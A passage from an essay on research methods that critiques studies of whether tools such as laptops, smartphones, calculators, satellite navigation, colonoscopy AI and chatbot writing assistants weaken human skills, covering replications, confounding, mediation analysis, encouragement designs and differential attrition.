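| Morehead and colleagues, 2 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.35 |
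| All four pooled | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The repeat studies again found that people who typed their notes copied more of the lecture word for word than people who wrote by hand, but the differences were much smaller than in the original study. Even the typists didn't come close to transcribing the talks. In Morehead and colleagues' first experiment, typists wrote an average of 171 words and people writing by hand wrote 134, on talks of roughly 2,800 words.

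The finding about learning did not hold up in the same way. In the first repeat, the longhand group answered 36% of the factual questions correctly, against 28% for typists, and the groups differed little on the conceptual ones. In the second, typists answered 30% of the conceptual questions correctly, against 23% for the longhand group, but this gap was not statistically significant. Longhand's pooled lead has a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.46 for factual questions and −0.07 to 0.40 for conceptual ones.

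*Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (Urry, Crittle and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first experiment with 142 students. Typists again wrote and copied more, but the quiz scores did not support the idea that longhand improves immediate learning. Pooled results from eight similar studies showed the same pattern. In both the original and repeat data, students who wrote more words did better on the quiz, so the length of typists' notes was probably not the problem. Students who copied more tended to score lower, but this result was not robust in the repeat.

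Neither team had enough students to rule out a modest effect. Morehead and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.76, taken from the original first experiment. When they compared the original groups with a simple t test (a standard test of the difference between two averages), the effect was 0.34, with a p-value of 0.17, so its size evidently depended a good deal on the method of analysis. By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect of 0.34 takes about 138 students per group. Urry and colleagues had about 70, and Morehead and colleagues had about 31 because only half of each group took the test on the first day.

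Longhand may therefore still have a small advantage. Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) pooled 24 studies in *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* and found that students who took and reviewed handwritten notes did better by about 0.25 standard deviations. Some of these studies were quasi-experiments without full random assignment, so more diligent students may have ended up in the longhand groups. But 0.25 is close to the pooled 0.22 and 0.17 from the direct comparisons. FORRT's *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard*, the atlas entry for the 2014 paper, records one replication as mixed and the other as failed, and both labels make the disagreement look larger than it is.

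The original test also left out the main use of notes, studying them later. Morehead and colleagues' second experiment included 32 students who watched the talk without taking notes, and they scored about as well on the immediate test as the note-takers. If taking notes barely affects scores on an immediate test, researchers will learn little from using one to compare two ways of taking them. The note-takers came back two days later and studied their notes for seven minutes before another test, but the laptop and longhand groups still did not differ significantly.

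Another problem in the first experiment was that the immediate test worked as practice for the delayed one. Two days later, students who had taken the immediate test answered 28% of the factual questions correctly, while students who had not taken it answered 18%. Morehead and colleagues dealt with this by giving the immediate test to only about half of each group. Studies of writing assistants face the same problem. If everyone in a chatbot study writes an unaided essay straight after the course, that essay may repair some of the loss that a second essay a month later is meant to detect.

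### A silent phone on the desk

Ward, Duke and colleagues proposed in *Brain Drain* (2017) that having a phone nearby may use up attention even if it is silent and nobody touches it. They reasoned that ignoring a phone takes mental effort, even for people who manage not to think about it. In their first experiment, 520 students silenced their phones and left them face down on the desk, kept them in a pocket or bag, or left them in another room. They then took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while solving sums, and a reasoning test, in which they completed visual patterns. Students did best with their phones in another room and worst with them on the desk.

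In a second experiment, with 275 students, working memory scores followed the same order. The desk group scored 4.67 points below the other-room group, an effect size of about 0.4 when calculated from the reported p-value. Switching the phone off made no difference, so incoming messages were probably not the cause. Phone location had no detectable effect on a separate test of sustained attention, as Ward and colleagues had predicted.

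These groups were large for this kind of research, but they differed in more than where their phones were. The other-room group left all their belongings in the lobby. The desk group left most of theirs there but brought in their phones "for use in a later study", which gave them something else to think about. The comparison would have been cleaner if the researchers had told every group about the later study.

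Ward and colleagues also reported that people who depended most on their phones suffered most from having them nearby. This result came from an exploratory 13-item questionnaire, which they divided into two scales according to how the answers clustered, leaving out two items that fitted neither. The pattern appeared on the scale for dependence (p = 0.04) but not on the one for emotional attachment. It may be real, but a later result conflicts with it. *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance* describes a memory experiment by Hartmann and colleagues that found no overall effect of the phone, although people with *low* dependence did better when it was absent.

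Ruiz Pardo and Minda preregistered a direct replication of the second experiment and found no difference between phone locations on either test. FORRT's *Brain Drain* lists two failed replications, from 2021 and 2022, but they are probably the preprint and published version of this one study, since both are by Ruiz Pardo and Minda and have nearly the same title and the same result.

Three meta-analyses then reached different conclusions from overlapping evidence. *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions* (Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of −0.02 across 166 effects from 33 studies, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.01. *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Böttger, Poschik and Zierer, 2023) found a significant negative effect overall, but it combined studies of phone presence with studies of phone use. *Does the Mere Presence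 of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?* (Parry, 2024) analysed each ability separately and found a significant negative effect only on working memory.

Much of the disagreement between the meta-analyses comes from which scores they averaged. If a nearby phone affects only working memory, including reading and mathematics scores will bring the average effect closer to zero. Parry's estimate for working memory was −0.20, about half of what Ward and colleagues found in their second experiment. Since Parry ran six meta-analyses, one significant result could be due to chance, but working memory was one of the abilities Ward and colleagues had said a phone would affect. A small reduction in working memory is therefore more plausible than the overall average suggests.

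More studies of the usual size would not show whether the mere presence of a phone affects cognition. In *Does the Mere Presence of Smartphones Impact Cognition in the High School Classroom?*, le Roux, Parry and Feldman (2025) note that most of these studies have 20 to 50 participants in total. With 25 people in each of two groups and a true effect of 0.2, a study has about an 11% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the phone had no effect. Parry found that average power across the field was between 5% and 20%, so we would expect mostly non-significant results whether or not a small effect exists.

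le Roux and colleagues took the question into two South African high schools, where pupils had 20 minutes to solve 20 visual patterns. In the first school, 195 boys had their phones on their desks or in the schoolbags beside them. In the second, which had 115 girls, 25 of the pupils gave their phones to the teacher in sealed envelopes. There was no clear evidence that a phone on the desk did any harm. The test was weaker than its numbers suggest, though. In the boys' school the researchers assigned whole classes, five to each condition, so differences between classes could hide or imitate an effect. Ward and colleagues had not found a significant difference between desk and bag either. Their clear difference was between the desk and another room, a comparison that the boys' school did not make.

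Even a successful replication would have shown only the effect of having a phone nearby. Students whose phones were in the next room had presumably owned phones for about as long as the other students, so the experiments did not test how years of phone use affect working memory.

### Calculators in lessons and on tests

Calculators give a closer parallel to writing assistants, because schools want pupils to be able to do some of the work without them. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of classroom studies as evidence that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, both in solving problems and in carrying out procedures such as dividing one fraction by another. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54.

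Their summary does not separate tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. Both meta-analyses found better results when students could use a calculator on the test. This is evidence about assisted performance, and it is unsurprising because calculators do arithmetic correctly.

Results from tests taken without a calculator are more relevant to whether the tool changed its users. Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who had used calculators in lessons generally improved their paper-and-pencil skills more than pupils who had not. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to harm basic skills. Ellington found mixed results on tests taken without a calculator, but no sign that calculators had hindered students' skills.

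These findings are good evidence that a tool can do part of a task without weakening the user's ability to do it. In Hembree and Dessart's favourable results, though, pupils used calculators alongside traditional teaching. They still learned procedures and practised them by hand, so the calculator supplemented practice more than it replaced it. The fourth-grade result is what one would expect if a tool does more harm while children are still learning the procedure it performs, but a single exception among many grades could also be chance.

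How far the calculator findings apply to chatbots depends mainly on what students stop practising. A student who uses a chatbot only to check her grammar is in a similar position to the pupils who learned long division first. But no calculator in these studies did the equivalent of writing a whole essay, which would include choosing which problem to solve. Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. This difference may make generative AI more harmful than those tools, but they describe that idea as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

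### Years of navigation aids and other technology

Experiments that last an hour or a school term cannot show what a tool does over decades. Long-term studies can, in principle, but they nearly always compare people who chose how much to use the tool.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, they retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in the spatial memory that relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps people form mental maps.

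Participants took the tests without the navigation aid, which is the right way to check for a lasting change, and the second round measured change within the same people. But a worsening sense of direction could also lead people to use navigation aids more. Dahmani and Bohbot replied that heavy users had started using the aid for reasons other than feeling they had a poor sense of direction. This weakens the objection, but people may not notice a gradual decline, or may explain their use in some other way.

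The second round included only 13 people, which is a further reason for caution. With that few people, even a correlation of 0.6 between navigation use and decline would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.87, or from almost no relationship to a very strong one. One heavy user who had a bad day at the second test could change the result.

Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Margondai and colleagues describe this as support for "technological reserve", the idea that using technology helps protect the mind, over "digital dementia", the idea that it causes decline.

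The same association could appear without any protection if healthier people use more technology. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 75, 300 have early memory trouble that no doctor has noticed. The trouble makes smartphones hard to use, so only 90 of these 300 use one, compared with 490 of the other 700. Over the next five years, half of the people with early trouble and a tenth of the others become impaired, and smartphone use doesn't affect anyone's risk.

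Among the 580 smartphone users, 94 (45 + 49) become impaired, or 16%. Among the 420 non-users, 126 (105 + 21) do, or 30%. The users have about half the risk, even though phone use has no effect on impairment in this example.

Education and income could add to the gap, because people with more of either tend to use more technology and to stay mentally healthy for longer. Researchers can remove some of the bias by comparing people of similar age, schooling and recorded health, but they cannot match people on memory problems that nobody has recorded. Leaving out everyone who becomes impaired in the first few years helps, since many of them were probably already declining when the study began. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 400,000 people would make the estimate in the example more precise but would not reduce the bias.

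The navigation and ageing results are also compatible with each other. Someone can get worse at finding their way across town and still be far from cognitively impaired, and "technology use" includes many activities besides navigation, some of which may be good for people. Neither result is strong evidence about cause. The best way to get stronger evidence would be to give navigation aids to a random half of a group of willing drivers for a year, then ask the whole group to find their way without the aids.

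### Warning signs in a study of any tool

A failed repeat of one tool's effect is not evidence that another tool has none. A finding that silent phones don't affect reasoning would be very little evidence about a chatbot that writes a student's argument, because the two would have to work in quite different ways. The same caution applies to different effects of a single tool. The laptops in Morehead and colleagues' experiments ran only a word processor, so the experiments did not test distraction. Morehead and colleagues cite classroom studies in which students did better on the final test when teachers did not allow laptops, and the note-taking repeats are not evidence against those studies.

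The weaknesses in the designs do carry over from one tool to another. Any of the following is a reason to trust a study of writing assistants less:

- The groups are small. With about 30 people in each, a study can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.7 or more, and a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect.
- The outcome is indirect. Typists copied more words without clearly learning less, and an assistant could likewise change how a writer's sentences look without changing her skill.
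- The analysis was flexible. Be wary if the researchers picked the subgroup, questionnaire scale or exclusions after seeing the data, especially if the headline result depends on that choice.
- There is no delayed test, or everyone has already taken an earlier test that could have served as practice.
- The only test allows the tool, so it measures assisted performance.
- People decided for themselves how much to use the tool, and those who were already struggling had a reason to use it more, or less.
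- The groups differ in something besides the tool, such as what the researchers told them to expect or how much unaided practice they had.

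## Separating the assistant's effect from differences between users

Suppose a survey finds that people who use AI a lot reason worse than people who use it little. It is tempting to conclude that AI harms reasoning, but the survey alone does not establish that. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People who use AI more get lower scores on a measure of reasoning.
2. The measure reflects how well people reason.
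3. Heavy and light users do not differ in some other way that accounts for the gap.
4. Weak reasoning does not itself lead people to use AI more.
5. Therefore, using AI makes people reason worse.

A survey gives direct evidence only for the first premise. If the third is false, the result is confounded, meaning that another factor, such as age, affects both how much people use AI and how they score. If the fourth is false, there is reverse causation, meaning that the supposed effect is partly the cause. Either problem could produce the gap even if AI did no harm.

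### A survey of AI use and critical thinking

*AI tools in society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between AI use and critical thinking in a survey of 666 adults in the United Kingdom. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Even the first premise is less secure than it appears from the correlation of −0.68, because another table in the paper gives −0.49 for the same two variables, AI use and critical thinking. The paper's own regression fits the smaller figure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one variable explains in the other, which is 46% for −0.68 and 24% for −0.49. The regression predicts critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms. All eight together explain 24% of the variation in scores, so AI use alone cannot explain 46%. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a duplicated table and did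 not address the two correlations.

Still, an association of −0.49 would be substantial if it held in the general population. But Gerlich recruited through social media, and 48% of the participants had doctorates, so its size there could be quite different.

A more serious problem with the second premise is that the questionnaire printed with Gerlich's paper contains no questions that test reasoning, although Gerlich describes the critical thinking scale as drawing on an established test. The scale's eight items ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they compare sources or reflect on their own biases, and four of them mention AI. Someone who agrees with "I question the assumptions underlying the information provided by AI tools" may be a careful thinker or may just distrust AI. People who distrust AI probably also use it less, which would produce a negative correlation between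 AI use and critical thinking scores whether or not they reason well.

Measuring both AI use and thinking habits with one questionnaire adds to the problem. A participant who wants to seem thoughtful can report checking sources often and relying on AI rarely. The two answers would then be related because both were shaped by the wish to seem thoughtful.

The wording of a scale can also favour people who use AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university about their academic writing. As is common in this research, the outcome questions asked students whether they agreed that they use AI tools to achieve some result. The students who used AI most selectively and critically scored lowest. Hossain argues that such scales measure how much AI contributes to the work, which is convincing given the wording.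 But the outcomes were self-reported, so the survey does not show that the selective students write better without AI.

Hossain's survey also shows why the third premise is doubtful for student writers. First-generation students (those whose parents did not go to university) tended to rely more on AI, as did students who thought it was useful and easy to use. For ethical reasons, about 13% of students declined to use it. Comparing the essays of heavy users and non-users at this university would therefore mean comparing groups with different family backgrounds and convictions, and probably different earlier schooling.

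Age is a plausible confounder in Gerlich's survey, since the youngest participants used AI most and had the lowest critical thinking scores. The regression adjusts for education but not age. Adjusting for age would help, but it would not account for differences between users that the survey didn't record.

People who find it hard to judge an argument have more reason to ask a chatbot to do it. A single survey cannot show whether the difficulty or the chatbot use came first. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help establish the order, although a lasting trait could still influence both their earlier reasoning and their later AI use.

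### Why a mediation analysis does not help

Gerlich also proposes that AI use leads to cognitive offloading, which reduces critical thinking. A mediation analysis estimated the total effect of AI use at −0.42, of which −0.25 passed through offloading. The analysis assumes, but does not test, that no unmeasured factor connects AI use, offloading and critical thinking, and that the causes run in the proposed order. The mediation result therefore does not by itself strengthen the evidence that AI use is the cause.

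A small calculation shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that AI use has no effect on anyone, and neither does offloading. All three sets of answers depend on one trait, which is how much a person dislikes working things out. The trait has a correlation of 0.81 with AI use, 0.89 with offloading and −0.84 with critical thinking. If nothing else connects the answers, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the trait:

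- AI use and offloading: 0.81 × 0.89 = 0.72
- AI use and critical thinking: 0.81 × (−0.84) = −0.68
- Offloading and critical thinking: 0.89 × (−0.84) = −0.75

These are exactly the three correlations in Gerlich's summary table. A mediation analysis of them would estimate that about 57% of the effect of AI use passes through offloading, close to the 60% that Gerlich found, even though AI use has no effect in this example.

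Either such a trait or Gerlich's account could produce the survey's correlations, so they cannot be used to choose between the two explanations. Gerlich acknowledges that the survey relies on self-reports and that its sample may be biased, and calls for experiments that vary how much people use AI.

### Doctors before and after AI arrived

Comparing people with their own earlier performance avoids some of these problems, because a person's schooling and temperament change little in a few months. The best-known example for AI comes from medicine rather than writing. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres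 introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). The study amounts to a withdrawal test in real work, with a result that matters to patients.

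#### How the centres assigned cases

Budzyń and colleagues report that the centres were taking part in a trial that assigned screening patients to AI or no AI by date. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Their own analysis covered patients who came for diagnostic examinations, who got whichever setting applied that day. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomised. Later accounts can give the impression that this comparison was randomised. Cash and colleagues, for example, write that after the AI arrived, access to it was "randomly provided for some cases but not others".

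If the dates were assigned at random, comparing AI days with other days once the system was in place would fairly show how much the AI helps doctors who already work with it. Whether the dates were random matters less for the main result, which compares autumn with winter, because nobody assigned patients or doctors to a season at random. A randomised test of deskilling would have needed some doctors to work with the AI for months while others did not have it at all.

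#### What else changed

The later patients were more often male and slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues reply that men have more adenomas, so a higher share of men should have raised the detection rate. Younger patients have fewer, which would lower the rate, but adjusting for sex and for being over 60 barely changed the result. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after the AI was introduced, and 31% lower after adjustment. Zhou still expects some confounding to remain. For instance, the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so adjustment can't fully account for it.

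Another change, the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, is harder to dismiss. It freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those examined with AI. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that a heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or given them less time. That is possible, but some of the new examinations presumably replaced screening ones, so total workload may have risen much less than the number of study patients. The change in patients seems the bigger concern, since people who had been waiting may have been at lower risk than those the centres saw first. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension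 as a possible confounder.

Results from the days when doctors used AI strengthen this concern. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If AI helped here too, detection on AI days should have been higher than in the earlier period, unless something else lowered it. That could have been deskilling, if doctors had become less vigilant in general, or a lower-risk group of patients, with no change in the doctors. The fall on AI days was not statistically significant, so this comparison is not conclusive.

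#### Nineteen doctors and the other outcomes

The study had 1,443 patients, but a claim about deskilling concerns its 19 doctors. Most of them had lower detection rates afterwards, and four had higher ones. The decline was very uneven. Among the five women, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that chance could easily explain. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, since a group that scores unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time. They also say that there were too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably.

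Margondai and colleagues report a further objection, that the other outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.07), a drop of about a fifth. This is in the same direction as the main result, so it hardly counts against deskilling. Detection of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most, stayed level at 0.06 per examination. But these are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a fall or rise of about half, so the study can't show whether their detection changed.

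Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. They might, for example, have spent less time looking for growths. Doctors do this while withdrawing the camera, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long that took. They defend the short study period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons other than AI. That argument counts against a gradual decline unrelated to AI, but it also makes a rapid loss caused by AI more surprising. A change of habit is easier to believe, and it could still harm patients.

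van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the original paper, suggest that doctors may redirect attention to other parts of the examination when AI reliably takes over one part. Budzyń and colleagues answered this and other letters by saying that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that only rigorous trials can show whether the effect is genuine. This is a fair description of what they found.

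#### A study with the opposite result

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed seemed to improve. The study was longer and larger, with 4,712 patients in the analysis, but it too had no group of doctors who never used the AI, and such doctors might have improved as much or more.

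Okumura and colleagues used propensity score matching, which pairs people who had a similar chance of receiving the AI given their recorded characteristics. Even so, doctors found invasive cancer in 31 of the patients examined without AI and 16 of those examined with it. The *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, matching on recorded characteristics left the groups noticeably unequal, and the same could happen when matching heavy and light users of a writing assistant.

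### What random assignment repairs and what it leaves open

Random assignment deals with both confounding and reverse causation, because students' characteristics don't affect who is offered the chatbot. But it determines only what researchers offer people, and people may not follow their assignments.

#### Hidden use in the control group

Control participants can open a chatbot in another tab. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gives one of the few estimates of how often this happens. In its experiment, 31% of the control group left the page during the task, compared with 19% of the group that had an AI assistant. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group. For another 7%, the word count jumped as abruptly as it did for people pasting from the assistant. The estimated share of the control group using AI was therefore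 13%, with 11% among less educated participants and 15% among more educated ones.

That figure is probably a lower limit, because someone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in gradually would escape both checks. It also covers only one online session. Students writing essays over a term would have many more opportunities and a stronger motive.

The usual response is an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did. This preserves the benefit of random assignment but tends to make the effect look smaller. In this experiment, AI use differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If using a chatbot lowered later unaided scores by 0.5 standard deviations, the groups would differ by about 0.35. By Lehr's formula, detecting this smaller difference takes about 131 people per group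 instead of 64.

Hidden use during the withdrawal test is worse, because it can bias the result in either direction. Students who have grown used to a chatbot may be more tempted to consult one secretly, which would mask any loss of skill. Students should write at least the final essay under supervision.

#### People who refuse to work without AI

Some people will not join a study that might require them to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this while measuring whether AI speeds up software developers. In its experiments, which did not test writing, METR decides at random whether a developer may use AI on each task. By February 2026, significantly more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some may have declined because of the lower pay. Dubach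 reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that between 30% and 50% of participating developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

METR concluded that its data had become unreliable and probably understated the speedup, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. A study of writing skill could have a similar problem. The students who depend most on a chatbot may be the ones who could lose the most skill and the least likely to agree to a term without it. The students in Hossain's survey who objected to AI might refuse to join a group that had to use it.

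If people decline to take part before being randomly assigned to a group, the comparison is still fair, but it applies only to those who would have accepted either group. If they leave after learning which group they are in, the groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers can check for this problem, called differential attrition, by reporting dropout in each group, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) does for an experiment on fractions.

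#### Comparing different ways of using the tool

After a randomised trial, researchers often divide the AI group by how people used the assistant. They may find that students who asked a chatbot for hints later wrote better alone than students who asked for whole essays. This comparison is not randomised, because students chose how to use the chatbot, and stronger writers may have preferred hints. The same problem affects comparisons between people who asked for help and people who did not. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) makes such a comparison in a logic-puzzle experiment, alongside its randomised one. To find out whether hints are better than finished essays, researchers should randomly assign students to a chatbot that gives only hints or one that writes the essay.

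### Randomising encouragement or cost

When researchers can't forbid people from using AI, they can randomise something that makes them more or less likely to use it. In an encouragement design, they might give a random half of the students a free subscription or a short demonstration. They could instead discourage use by charging a random group a fee or making the chatbot slower for them. Everyone can still choose whether to use AI, so refusal is less of a problem.

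Suppose that 20% of students use a chatbot without encouragement and 60% use it with encouragement. At the end of term, all of them write an essay alone, and the encouraged group averages 2 marks less. The encouraged group contains three kinds of student:

| Kind of student | Share | Uses it if not encouraged | Uses it if encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to encouragement | 40% | No | Yes |
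| Would not use it either way | 40% | No | No |

Random assignment makes the same mixture likely in the other group. Encouragement changes the behaviour of only 40% of students, so they must account for the whole difference of 2 marks. The estimated effect on them is

−2 / (0.60 − 0.20) = −5 marks

Researchers can also correct for hidden AI use in an ordinary trial by dividing the gap in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their rates of AI use. In the productivity experiment, that difference was 70 percentage points, so they would divide by 0.7.

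The calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment. One is that encouragement affects scores only by changing whether students use the chatbot. Suppose the demonstration also suggested that essays no longer matter, and this alone lowered the score of everyone who saw it by 1 mark. Chatbot use would then account for only 1 mark of the difference, and the true effect would be −2.5, half the estimate. Because the calculation divides by 0.4, it multiplies any such error by 2.5.

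The method assumes that encouragement doesn't lead any student to use the chatbot less. A few such students can distort the result, because the calculation attributes the whole difference between the groups to students who used the chatbot more when encouraged. Encouraged students also must not affect the others, for instance by sharing their subscriptions.

This estimate assumes that use is either yes or no, or at least changes in a simple way. If encouragement also led existing users to rely on the chatbot for far more of their work, some of the 2-mark difference would come from them. Researchers also need an accurate count of users. If 35% of the students without encouragement were using the chatbot and 15% hid it, the real difference in use would be 25 percentage points and the estimate would be −8 marks.

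Even when all this holds, −5 is the average effect on students who use the chatbot because they were encouraged to. It may not apply to enthusiasts who would pay for it themselves, whom most discussions of dependence are about. The design also needs many more participants. With a standard deviation of 10 marks, detecting a difference of 2 takes 400 students per group, compared with 64 if researchers could directly compare use with no use and detect the full difference of 5.

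The picture-copying experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues illustrates a design that makes help harder to get, though it tested memory. Making students wait for each look at the model they were copying cut the average number of looks by 1.3 and raised later recall by 1.2 pictures, which suggests a gain of about 0.9 pictures for each look avoided. That estimate is too high if students also used the wait to rehearse. A slow chatbot would raise the same problem, because it gives a writer time to think.

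### Outages and bans

Events outside a researcher's control sometimes change who can use AI. Such a natural experiment is useful if its timing is unrelated to how well people were about to perform. An unexpected chatbot outage one afternoon nearly meets this condition, because strong and weak writers both lose access. A researcher could compare people's work during the outage with their work on ordinary afternoons, and use people who never had the chatbot to account for anything else unusual about that day.

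Measuring how users perform during a chatbot outage would show how much they depend on the tool at that moment, but not whether they had lost a skill or never had it. Outages are also short and disruptive, so a poor result might partly reflect surprise, or people putting off work until the chatbot returned.

Bans last longer, so they are better suited to studying skill. Suppose one school district bans chatbots and a similar one does not. Over the next year, average marks on supervised essays rise by 3 in the first district and by 1 in the second. If marks would otherwise have risen equally in both, the ban raised them by 2. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences estimate. The assumption of equal trends is more believable if marks in the two districts had moved together for several years before the ban, and less believable if the first district imposed the ban because its marks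 had just fallen, since they might have recovered anyway.

A school ban on chatbots may do little to reduce their use if pupils can still use them at home. An estimate of the ban's effect would still be useful to a district considering one, but a small effect would not show that chatbots are harmless. To estimate the chatbots' own effect, researchers would have to measure how much the ban reduced their use and assume that it did not affect essays in other ways, such as by prompting teachers to set more writing in class.

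The same comparison would have strengthened the Polish study. Screening was suspended nationally, so the suspension should also have affected centres that had not introduced AI. If detection rates at those centres had also fallen by 6 points over the same months, AI would probably not have caused the fall in the study. The case for deskilling would be much stronger if their rates had stayed level, even without random assignment.

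## Performance immediately after the assistant is removed

A randomised withdrawal test can take as little as fifteen minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues let people practise with an AI assistant for several minutes, then took it away and immediately set them more problems of the same kind. They recruited 1,222 people for three such experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. None tested writing, but researchers could use the same procedure with short essays.

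### The withdrawal test step by step

The larger fraction experiment had 667 participants from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 349 of them to an AI group and 318 to a control group. The session then had three stages:

1. Everyone solved three easy problems alone, such as 3/5 + 1/4, and saw the correct solution after each one.
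2. Everyone did 11 practice problems of increasing difficulty. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The control group's sidebar showed only the solutions to the three easy problems.
3. Both sidebars disappeared, and everyone did three final problems alone.

The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". They could also skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and right answers earned no extra money, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The solve rate is the share of the final problems that a person answered correctly, with skipped problems counted as wrong.

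The smaller fraction experiment came first and had 354 participants. It had no pretest, and its control group had no sidebar. In the reading experiment, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. Most of the questions asked how the author of one text would respond to the other. Each person answered one question alone, five for practice and three at the end.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solve rate, AI group | Solve rate, control group | Effect size on solve rate (95% interval) | Skip rate, AI group | Skip rate, control group |
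|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, smaller | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, larger | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% | 1% |

The AI groups did better while they had the assistant and worse after it was removed. They also skipped more of the final problems, although this difference was not significant in the larger experiment on fractions (p = 0.24). It was significant in the reading experiment, but a skip rate of 8% among 85 people with three questions each is only about 20 skipped questions, which as few as seven people could have produced.

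### How exclusions can produce an effect

The effect sizes in the two fraction experiments, −0.45 and −0.20, may differ so much mainly because of which participants Liu and colleagues excluded. In the smaller experiment, they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. They wanted to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but the AI group had an assistant during the practice problems, so such people could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions reduced the control group from 163 to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185.

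The researchers' own exclusion rule caused differential attrition. It removed weak participants from one group but kept them in the other, so the groups that took the final test were no longer alike.

A rough calculation suggests that the exclusions could account for nearly all of the effect in the smaller experiment. They removed 26% of the control group. If 26% of the AI group would also have failed without help, that is about 50 people, of whom only 6 were excluded. Suppose the other 44 solved a tenth of the final problems. Without them, the remaining 141 people in the AI group would average 72% instead of 57%, and the gap with the control group would fall from 17 points to 2. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but not an extreme one for people who would have solved at most 2 of 12 practice problems without help.

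The US Office of Population Affairs (2023) standard allows attrition rates to differ between groups by about 6 percentage points when a study loses 10% of its participants overall, and by about 4 points when it loses 30%. The smaller fraction experiment lost 14% overall, and the rates differed by 23 points.

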